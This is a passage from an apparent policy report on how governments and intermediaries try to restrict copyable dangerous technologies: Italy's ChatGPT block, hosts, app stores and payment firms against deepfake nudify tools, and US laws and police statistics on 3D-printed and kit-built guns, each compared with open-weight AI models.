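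Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day, the block raised searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. The effect faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's address, rose by about 9% over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, which remained available.

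Output stayed down for a month, which would be hard to explain if everyone had got around the block within days, so the block probably did stop some people. Those people probably included employees. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, and their first paper found an effect only among users with an organisational affiliation, although their revision did not repeat that comparison. Neither team studied misuse, but a fraudster who needs a chatbot for one afternoon has a stronger motive to install a VPN than an employee whose manager might object.

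Longer restrictions seem to have done no better against determined users. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) describes a classifier trained to recognise wording typical of early ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, and China also restricted it. By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was higher in the countries without legal access. The gap was visible before Ernie Bot, a legal Chinese alternative, opened to the public, so Ernie Bot does not explain it. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, where scientists may have wanted more help with English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found the same pattern.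 But scientists are unusually skilled and motivated, and the restrictions may have kept out many casual users who never write preprints.

### Whom these rules reach

The three laws would treat the five developers from the rented office, and the people who use their model, quite differently depending on what each of them does:

| Situation | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
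| The five keep the model for their own research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| They sell access to it as a general chatbot | Must tell users they are talking to a machine; high-risk duties only if they intend such a use | Security assessment and filing | Exempt if marketing and terms of use rule out covered decisions |
| An employer uses it to rank applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Exempt if the tool stays inside the company | Notice, explanation and human review from January 2027 |
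| An anonymous user runs a downloaded copy to write fraudulent emails | Not a listed high-risk use; fraud law applies | No service provider to cut the user off; fraud law applies | Not a covered decision; fraud law applies |

The employer is the easiest to regulate. It has an office where an inspector can ask for records, applicants who can complain, and revenue to pay a fine. It also wants to stay in business, so many employers will comply before any inspector arrives, especially if their lawyers and insurers insist. A regulator gains leverage over the five developers once they start charging customers, because it can then threaten their income. It would lose that leverage if they published the weights anonymously and for free. The fraudster with a downloaded copy has no licence, customers or reputation to lose.

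## Model hosts, app stores, payment firms and other distributors

A fraudster who runs a copy of a model at home had to download it from a site, and that site usually has an office, staff and investors. People who sell an illegal AI service also depend on other firms for a server, a web address and a way to take payment. Lawmakers often regulate these intermediaries because there are few of them, they are easy to find, and they have a lot to lose. An intermediary may not know what a particular customer is doing, but once told, it can usually cut the customer off within hours.

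So far, the best test of this approach in AI involves fake sexual images of real people. Developers have published the weights of good image generators that run on a home computer, and others have adapted them to produce nudes. Nobody can recall those files, so governments, campaigners and payment firms have pressured the companies that host, advertise or collect money for the tools.

### What the law asks of intermediaries

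Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat a website as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. If a stranger uploads a harmful model to a hosting site, a victim generally cannot sue the site as the model's publisher, even if the site ignored complaints. Section 230 also protects sites that remove material in good faith, so a host can have strict rules or hardly any. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, copyright claims or, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking.

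Section 230 immunity covers only content that other people provide. A website that digitally undresses the person in an uploaded photo creates the new image itself, so it probably cannot rely on that immunity, although courts have decided little about AI output. A site that only hosts a model file has a much stronger claim to immunity.

Congress chose a different rule for copyright in 1998, known as notice and takedown. A host avoids damages if it promptly removes infringing material after the owner reports it. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, applies a similar rule to intimate images published without the person's consent, including those made by AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after the victim asks. The Act also makes publishing one a federal crime. It covers only the images, so it does not stop a site from distributing the software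 that makes them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more. A host that learns of illegal content must act quickly to keep its immunity. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them, whether or not anyone has complained.

### Six kinds of intermediary

| Intermediary | What it can block | Main legal duty | How a seller gets round it |
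|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | Downloads of the model | EU: act on notices of illegal content. US: little beyond criminal law and copyright | Upload the file elsewhere, or let users share it directly |
| App store | Installation on phones | EU: the largest stores must assess and reduce risks | Describe the app as something harmless, or sell through a website |
| Search engine | Discovery by new customers | EU: as for app stores | Links from adult sites, social media and chat groups |
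| Cloud host | The running service | EU: act on notices of illegal content | Rent a server from a firm that ignores complaints |
| Domain registrar | The web address | Court orders, and contract rules against phishing and malware | Register a new address |
| Payment firm | Income | Money-laundering law, bans on certain payments, card-network rules | Collect the money through somebody else's account |

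App stores have kept out apps that openly offer to make nudes, but they seem to depend on tips to find the rest. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store that were openly meant for this purpose. But *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude, often had apps in both stores. These findings can both be true because an app can be listed for a harmless use, such as replacing backgrounds or swapping friends' faces, that relies on much the same technique. Google deleted an app called Swap Faces and two others after reporters told it about them, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*.

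Search engines also bring customers to nudify sites. Offlimits found that one Google search led to pages that rank and promote them. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that direct visits, in which somebody types the address or uses a bookmark, made up 52.4% of traffic to the ten most popular sites. Search accounted for 25%, links from other websites 16.1%, social media 3.6% and display advertisements 2.7%. People who visit directly must have found the site somewhere first, so search and social media probably recruit more customers than their shares suggest. Still, removing a site from Google's results would have little effect on its existing customers. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that Meta blocks searches for "nudify" and is suing one provider over its advertisements, but Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify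 ads on Meta's platforms in 2025.

Cloud hosting is concentrated too. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. Customers could log in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Together, these three companies could disrupt most of the trade for a while, but a replacement server is cheap. Computer scientists who studied email spam around 2010 found that spammers could rent a server from a provider that ignored complaints for as little as $30 a month and buy web addresses in bulk for under a dollar each. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the addresses advertised in the spam, but if it had refused to serve the spammers, they could have used one of about 900 others.

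### Cutting off payments

The spam researchers wanted to know which part of the business would be hardest to replace. They collected links from spam advertising medicines, software and replica luxury goods, identified the sales organisation behind each site, and tried to buy the goods. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each purchase, so the card issuer's records showed which bank had collected the money for the seller. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 got as far as a bank's authorisation, and only 13 banks were involved. When the researchers weighted the sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, and one of the three, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

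A seller who lost his bank needed a new merchant account to accept card payments. Getting one took days or weeks because both the bank and the card network checked applicants. An investigator could identify the seller's new bank with one small purchase, so for once defenders could move faster than sellers. The team proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers.

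Trademark owners soon tried something similar. From November 2011, they made test purchases and complained to the card networks about the merchant accounts behind them. A follow-up study of more than 400 successful purchases from 40 sales organisations compared accounts that had drawn complaints with accounts that had gone out of use without one. Accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same seller.

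| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers changed banks and carried on. The share that stopped taking payments was only three percentage points higher after complaints, a gap that could easily be chance with 48 accounts. The study still concluded that the method was effective, because changing banks was expensive. Sellers lost sales while they looked for a new bank, and the old bank would probably keep a security deposit that often exceeded $1 million.

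Persistence seems to have mattered a great deal. One large manufacturer went after every seller of counterfeit copies of its software, and then after every new account the seller opened. Purchases stopped working on 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, and a participant in a Russian-language forum announced that all the software programmes had closed. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and purchases stopped working on 4 of the 32 accounts that drew them.

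The remaining sellers adapted. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products, which left it without grounds to complain, and another ran its payments through the account of a car-rental agency in Spain. Some pharmacies began asking for a scan of the customer's identity card to expose investigators. This also put off real customers, and one marketer said only about a tenth of his orders were now going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment processors that used shared blacklists to block test purchases while letting ordinary orders through.

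Payment firms can also cut off people who have broken no law. EFF, an American digital rights group, cites a 2005 "voluntary" agreement with law enforcement under which card companies effectively ended one legal kind of online sale without any statute or court judgment. They have also blocked sites that discuss sexual fetishes, which is constitutionally protected speech. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on anti-counterfeiting programmes, warns that Visa, MasterCard and PayPal have such a large market share that a site may be unable to replace them, and that they have wide latitude to decide what is inappropriate. A site owner who loses his account by mistake may have nobody to appeal to.

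### Adapted image generators

The spammers wanted money, which made them vulnerable to their banks, but people who adapt image generators often give the results away. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 model variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also labelled by hand 2,083 variants from Civitai and the larger model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

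About 80% of the celebrity variants were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust an existing model without changing most of its parameters. According to the tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, making one takes about 20 photographs of the person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and as little as 15 minutes. Companies such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had already done the expensive part, training the underlying generators, and had published theirs, Stable Diffusion and Flux, for general use. A host that wanted to stop the misuse entirely would have to remove those generators too, which would also affect people who use them for ordinary illustration.

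Both sites' rules left gaps. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, but hosted almost 200 of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues identified. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but allowed variants that could produce them as long as the sample images were decent, so uploaders chose decent samples and added tags like "sexy". Civitai was much stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants made for photorealistic images of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, so hosts seem able to enforce a rule when they want to.

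In 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The pressure worked because the site needed to accept cards. It would have had little effect on the uploaders, whose celebrity variants had earned them about $1,500 in tips altogether.

The ban removed a very large collection of models from the site where most people looked for them. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Other copies may have gone to sites and private groups that nobody was tracking. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in December 2025 that many were still on Hugging Face. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its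 guidelines, and encouraged people to report it.

Hugging Face changed its terms of service after Australia's online safety regulator warned it about sexual material involving children, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. But new terms do not determine what the models on the site will do. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face one plainly worded request to undress the person in a photo, and seven did so (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The team also set up a decoy app that recorded requests without producing images. The app received over 1,000 requests in a week, according to Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026). Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress somebody in an uploaded photo. Only 3% of the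 apps that AI Forensics checked had filters of their own.

AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app on Hugging Face can make such images, and argues that the company could run something similar. This looks feasible for apps on a host's own servers, but the host can't control a model after someone downloads it. Testing is also much harder for a general model that can do thousands of things, most of them useful. A host can delete a LoRA of an actress without inconveniencing anyone who has a good reason to have it. But if a small team uploads a capable general model, the host has to decide whether to deprive everyone of it because a few people will misuse it.

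### Lawsuits, bans and traffic

Nudify websites are easier targets than free model files because they are businesses. Most charge as little as $1 per image, and some of them may together take in up to $36 million a year, according to a WIRED estimate cited in The Indian Express' *YouTube, X funnel millions of visits to AI deepfake ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 22 such tools. The lawsuit led to two settlements and shut down 11 websites in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, though Chiu said more people needed to take responsibility for the problem.

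MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sharing fake pornography of real people, closed in May 2025, about a week after it became clear that the Take It Down Act would pass. The site attributed the closure to a service provider's permanent withdrawal, and it is hard to say how much the Act contributed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined the aftermath of both events and reached the conclusion in its title. The makers of nudifier tools were not much discouraged either. In the two weeks after Congress passed the Act, ten nudifiers still had a presence on mainstream platforms, and more of them were offering to turn a single photo into a short explicit video, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*.

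In Britain, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime under the Online Safety Act 2023, but using the tools that make such images was still legal in November 2025, according to the charity Internet Matters. The government had by then proposed stricter rules for child abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce them, with up to five years in prison. A possession offence applies even to someone who never shares a picture, though the police would first have to find the generator on that person's computer.

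The British regulator Ofcom has used rules on age checks, fining the company behind Undress.cc £50,000 for failing to keep children out. The company blocked British visitors soon after the investigation opened. Biometric Update reports that a provider of three of the world's most popular nudify services withdrew from Australia after an official warning from the regulator there. The three had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. Some of those users will have switched to another site or used a VPN, as Italians did when their government blocked ChatGPT. Others, particularly schoolchildren acting on impulse, may have given up. There were many alternatives, though. ISD counted 181 nudify sites, of which 163 appeared to be reachable from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two of those had any check that visitors were adults.

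The AI Act's ban on tools for making intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines in the Act's highest tier. Dotekomanie reports AI Forensics' objection that such bans mainly target finished apps, while the models for building new ones stay on hosting sites. On the ban's first day, the European Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Using both laws makes sense because the apps' operators may be anywhere, while all four services do a great deal of business in Europe.

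Nine of the ten most visited nudify sites in the EU were still online that day, according to a test by Indicator and the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which the Austrian Green party publicised (Grüne, 2026). None of the ten rejected the researchers' AI-generated test photo, and five returned a nude for free. All ten used Cloudflare, eight accepted Google logins, and at least five took payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Lakatos had already found that some sites took card payments through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech, much as the spammers had used other firms' accounts. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other EU countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

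One day is too short to judge a ban, but the earlier measures have had longer, and traffic did not fall. Ten leading nudify sites that Indicator tracks had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. The main address of one of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. A year later, the ten sites in the EU test drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in a month, but these may be different sites, so the actual increase could be much smaller.

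Traffic rose, but the tools were also improving, and visits might have grown faster without the pressure. The measures removed individual sites, openly labelled apps and Civitai's collection of content depicting real people. Some of that activity moved elsewhere, most visibly to Hugging Face. The large paid sites stayed in business, and their suppliers mostly kept serving them. So these sites have not really faced the method that worked best against counterfeit software, which was to pursue every seller's payments and then every replacement account.

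The EU ban should produce better evidence. About 6.3 million of the October 2026 visits, roughly a sixth, came from the EU. If that share falls over the next year while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably working, although VPN use would make it look more effective than it is.

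## 3D-printed firearms: rules on files, parts and printers

Since 2013, American authorities have been trying to control 3D-printed guns, another dangerous product that starts as a file anyone can copy. A 3D printer follows a digital design to build an object from thin layers of plastic. In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation co-founded by Cody Wilson, published the files for the first working, fully printed handgun. Wilson wanted to make it technologically impossible for the state to regulate firearms.

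Police normally trace a gun by its serial number, which leads from the manufacturer to a dealer and then to the first buyer. Homemade guns often have no serial number, so they are called "ghost guns". People who build one can also avoid the background check that a licensed dealer has to run. Most of the ghost guns police have found came from commercial kits of nearly finished parts, and only a few came from printers. Governments have regulated the files, the kits and, most recently, the printers, and the rules on kits have worked best so far.

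### Design files

Days after the release, the US State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take the files down. It argued that posting weapons data online amounted to exporting it to foreigners, which requires government approval. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, claiming that the order violated its First Amendment right to free speech. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a federal appeals court refused in 2016 to let the files back online while the lawsuit continued. The judges reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were out, so releasing them by mistake would do permanent harm, while delaying them by mistake would do only temporary harm. They did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018, the government settled and let Defense Distributed sell its files to Americans. A State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling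 because the government would probably have lost on free speech grounds.

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws, and the company took its files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law also bans printing guns or gun parts without a licence. A 2022 amendment raised the offence to a more serious grade, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

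The law changed what Defense Distributed does. When it put its files back on its website in 2020, it began to screen visitors and refuse people in New Jersey who had no federal firearms licence. Other people who share gun files are harder to reach. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) describes how enthusiasts moved to file hosts such as Odysee and chat platforms such as Rocket.Chat after YouTube and Reddit restricted them. An English court has convicted a man for possessing such files, but the police have to find the files before they can enforce a ban on possession. The same would be true of Britain's proposed ban on possessing certain image generators.

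### When code counts as speech

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged New Jersey's law in court. They argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Its opinion, which Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) reprints, holds that code can fall under the First Amendment, but only if the person claiming protection shows that the use in question communicates ideas. A judge should consider:

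- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is in a language that programmers read or in a form meant only for machines
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- whether its purpose is to do something, to express something, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Another appeals court had taken a broader view of code as speech in 2000. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The Third Circuit replied that a score has no purely functional use, while a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. It considered code closer to aeronautical charts, which contain information but which courts have treated as products. It also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of doing so, but the kick is not protected speech.

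The ruling settles very little about gun files because the court did not decide whether designs for printed guns are speech. Wilson called the ruling a "purposeful evasion of the question", according to Courthouse News. The trial judge had dismissed the case before anyone presented evidence, and the Third Circuit agreed with him because the complaint was too vague. The complaint listed many types of file, including some that New Jersey does not restrict, such as text files about federal gun laws, but did not explain which files the state's ban covered or what they communicated. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add these details, and they declined.

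The court also did not decide whether New Jersey's ban would survive if the files were speech. In 2001, the Second Circuit accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was a form of speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the software did.

On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices asked for a response on 24 September, which usually means that at least one is interested, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not announced a decision by 2 December. If it refuses the case, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding only in that circuit. Josh C notes that even a win for Defense Distributed might only send the case back to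 a lower court with a different test. New Jersey can enforce its law in the meantime.

The Third Circuit's test could matter a great deal for open-weight models. Researchers often publish weights to share their findings, which is a reason to call them speech. But a set of weights is billions of numbers that nobody reads, and most people download it only to run it. A court applying the test might well decide that the weights are functional and that the paper describing them is speech. This is a guess, since the ruling does not discuss AI models.

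### Parts kits

Federal law puts most of its duties on sellers of "firearms", a term that includes the frame or receiver, the central part that holds the firing mechanism. Kit companies sold nearly finished frames so they could argue that the product was not yet a firearm. Customers needed no background check, and many could assemble the gun in under 30 minutes with no more skill than furniture assembly requires, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence.

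The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) closed this gap with a rule that took effect in August 2022 and counts many kits and unfinished frames as firearms. Sellers must have a licence, put serial numbers on the parts and run a background check on each buyer. Anyone who may legally own a gun can still buy a kit and finish it at home.

In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule, holding that federal law covers at least some kits and unfinished frames. It did not consider whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that two of its provisions were unconstitutional. According to Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, O'Connor found that the provisions burden a Second Amendment right to make or repair guns for personal use. He also found them too vague, because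 words such as "readily" leave unclear when an unfinished piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm.

His order covers only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and only certain Defense Distributed products. The rule still applies to other sellers, and the order doesn't affect state laws on ghost guns. But the order includes future members of the foundation, so it seems anybody could gain its protection for those products by joining.

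### Polymer80 and the immunity of gun makers

Polymer80 dominated the kit trade. The Trace, citing federal data, reports that its products made up more than 88% of the ghost guns with an identifiable maker that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. Polymer80 shut down in 2024 after lawsuits, state bans and the federal rule.

In the United States, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against licensed gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Victims can still sue over a defective gun, or sue a seller who supplied someone the seller should have known was dangerous. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation led to the harm.

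State legislatures can use that last exception by passing new laws that companies can be sued for breaking. New York did so in 2021 with a law that lets officials and individuals sue gun companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep their products out of criminals' hands. Plaintiffs have used it against makers of ghost guns. The Supreme Court refused to hear the industry's challenge to the law in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won’t Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026).

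The available evidence does not show how much the lawsuits contributed to Polymer80's collapse. The federal rule took away much of its market at the same time, because a kit with a serial number and a background check had little advantage over an ordinary gun. David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told The Trace that sales would not have dropped so sharply if most customers had been hobbyists who enjoyed building guns.

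### Ghost guns in police statistics

The longest national series comes from the ATF, which counts the homemade guns that police recover and submit for tracing. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* reports a rise from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. The agency warns that the count rose partly because police got better at recognising and reporting these guns, and that many departments still do not submit all of them. Even so, homemade guns made up only about 4% of the crime guns that police traced in those years, according to Everytown (2026), a gun-control group that cites ATF data.

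The count rose 41% in 2022 and only 1% in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule. But it also includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one. Federal law already treated these as machine guns, and the kit rule was not aimed at them. Subtracting them changes the picture:

| Year | All homemade guns and devices traced | Conversion devices | Remainder |
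|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Excluding the devices, the number fell by about 11% in 2023. Police were still getting better at reporting homemade guns, so the real fall may have been larger.

California has the strongest evidence that law made a difference. The Trace reports that police there recovered nearly 11,000 ghost guns in 2021 and over 23% fewer in 2023. Recoveries of ordinary guns with serial numbers had stayed roughly level since 2019, so a general fall in gun crime does not explain the drop. That steady number also suggests that few people switched from ghost guns to ordinary ones. A switch to printed guns would not explain the drop either, because printed guns without serial numbers are presumably counted as ghost guns.

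However, California passed its own strict ghost gun laws in 2022, so its figures cannot be used to separate the effects of those laws from the effects of the federal rule. The surge also coincided with the pandemic, and some of it might have faded anyway. Federal data do not match the state's well either. The ATF traced 21,123 homemade guns from California in 2022 and 2023 combined, at least 1,600 more than the state's figures seem to allow.

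The later part of California's decline is harder to credit to the law. In July 2026, the state reported that recoveries of ghost guns had fallen 33% since 2021, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. If the two figures are comparable, recoveries fell by only about 13% between 2023 and 2025. The California Governor's Office (2026) reports that the state's violent crime rate fell by 10% and its homicide rate by 19% between 2024 and 2025, so the decline in recoveries after 2023 could be part of the general fall in crime. Two more state laws on ghost guns and illegal gun-making took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws* (2025). These laws will make future figures even harder to interpret.

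Other cities also reported declines in ghost gun recoveries between 2022 and 2023, from 500 to 407 in Washington, D.C., and from 54 to 21 in Pittsburgh. Many of these figures come from a brief that 20 cities sent to the Supreme Court in support of the rule, and cities with worse results would have had less reason to join.

Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns by 43 police departments fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Everytown has an interest in the result, since it says it led the campaign of lawsuits and regulation against the company, but the police departments supplied the counts. Recoveries of all crime guns also declined in those years, but this is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Even if total recoveries had fallen by a fifth, Polymer80's share of them would have dropped by 29%.

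### What gun owners report

Police statistics cover only the guns that police find. Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults in December 2024. Of the 4,059 gun owners, 138 had at least one homemade gun. Fletcher and colleagues estimate that 2.9 million adults own about 10.1 million homemade guns, roughly half of them without serial numbers. About two thirds came from kits or unfinished parts, and 16% from a 3D printer.

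The total is a rough estimate. It excludes one respondent who claimed to own 100 homemade guns. Including that answer would raise the total to 12.8 million.

The survey also asked about each owner's most recent homemade gun. Of those who had acquired it in the previous two years, after the federal rule took effect, 67% said they had gone through a background check, compared with 45% of those who had acquired theirs earlier. Serial numbers were also more common in the recent group (69% against 54%), but that difference could be due to chance. The recent group had only 40 people, and Fletcher and colleagues say their sample was too small to isolate the effect of the rule. People who build guns for criminals are also unlikely to say so in a survey. The results are consistent with the rule having brought many ordinary buyers into the background-check system, roughly as one would expect of a rule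 on shops.

### Displacement to printed guns

In early 2025, The Trace checked 12 online retailers known for kits and found that at least four were still selling them despite the rule. Defense Distributed switched to selling a desktop machine that cuts gun frames out of blocks of metal. The rule barely affected printed guns, because people can make them at home with plastic filament and parts from hardware stores, and printers cost as little as $200.

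Police are finding more printed guns. Michigan Public (2025), reporting on Everytown's research, says the number recovered in 20 cities with five years of data rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024. That is still only about 16 per city in 2024. An Everytown executive told Newsday that the rate of growth resembled that of gun kits in their early years. In 17 cities that Everytown had tracked earlier, recoveries of Polymer80 guns rose from none in 2017 to 757 in 2021.

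Displacement probably explains some of this increase, but not all. Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected 186 cases of printed guns or parts worldwide, mostly from news and police reports, and found a sharp rise from 2021, before the American rule took effect. They mention better designs, easier file sharing and more media attention as possible causes. Somebody fired a gun in only eight of the cases. Many cases never reach the news, so the count is not a reliable measure of how common printed guns are, but it suggests that criminals had not turned to them in large numbers by 2023.

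### Printers that refuse to print guns

Rules on kits do not stop people from printing guns, and sites outside a state's reach can host the files, so some legislators have turned to regulating printers. In 2026, New York adopted a law that requires technology to block the printing of guns. California has considered similar requirements in AB 2047, but the bill depends on a technical standard for the blocking software, and the standard may never be developed.

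In November 2024, the Spanish company Print&Go launched a program of this kind, which compares each print job with a database of known gun designs, uses AI to recognise the shapes of common parts, and blocks the job if it detects a gun. The company's founder told The Trace that it is useful in schools, where a few teachers have to supervise many students. Schools install the program voluntarily and want it to work, but a private owner who wants to print a gun would have reason to get around it. A law on new printers would also not affect those people already own.

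Accuracy is another difficulty. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches every gun part but wrongly blocks 1% of other jobs. It would then block about 100 harmless jobs for each gun part. Anyone writing a standard would have to decide how many such mistakes are acceptable and which shapes count as gun parts. Schwaar points out that courts are still arguing over which shapes count. A printer manufacturer will struggle to turn "readily" into code if a judge finds the word too vague for people to follow. Schwaar also notes that Judge O'Connor's view of the Second Amendment raises the question of whether a state may block home gun-making at all.

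The equivalent for AI would be a graphics card that blocked attempts to train or run dangerous models. This looks even harder, because a printer receives a complete design that software can compare with known guns, while a graphics card does much the same arithmetic for harmless and dangerous models.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The kit rule worked, as far as it did, because kits were commercial products. One company, Polymer80, made most of the kits that turned up in crimes, and it needed customers, shipping and a legal business. Its customers wanted convenience, and many presumably did not want a gun enough to learn how to print one. The rule therefore reduced the number of people with easy access, which is one term in the formula for expected harm. Free files had no comparable seller to regulate. A company that sells a ready-made fraud assistant is like Polymer80, while a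 set of open weights is like a gun design on a file-sharing site. A government could probably shut down the company but would struggle to remove the weights.

But AI lacks some of the limits that have kept printed guns rare. Each printed gun requires a machine, materials and hours of work, and may still be less reliable than a gun from a shop. Copying a model costs almost nothing, the copy is as good as the original, and one copy can write fraudulent emails to thousands of people. If general AI were cheap to train, a free model might also be as good as a commercial one.

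Americans also have little need for printed guns because ordinary guns are so widely available. Schaufelbühl told The Trace that in many parts of the world it may now be easier and cheaper to print a gun than to buy one. Fighters in Myanmar's civil war have reportedly used a partly printed model. The small American numbers may therefore reflect the supply of ordinary guns more than the difficulty of printing. Similarly, when a government restricts the main AI services, it removes the easy option, and more people may turn to free models.

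A rule on new sales also leaves existing products in circulation. Fletcher and colleagues' estimate implies that Americans still own nearly five million homemade guns without serial numbers. Police confiscate some of these every year, so Pucino expects recoveries to decline slowly as long as the government enforces the rule. Authorities can't remove a released AI model from circulation in the same way, because deleting one copy leaves all the others.

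Finally, police can count guns, and they can usually see whether one found at a crime scene has a serial number and often who made its parts. Records of these details made it possible to compare ghost guns with ordinary ones in California. But investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a fraudulent email. If a government banned one AI product and the number of frauds stayed the same, it might not know whether the ban had failed, criminals had switched to another model, or they had never used the banned one.

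## Malware and hacking tools: criminal law and export controls

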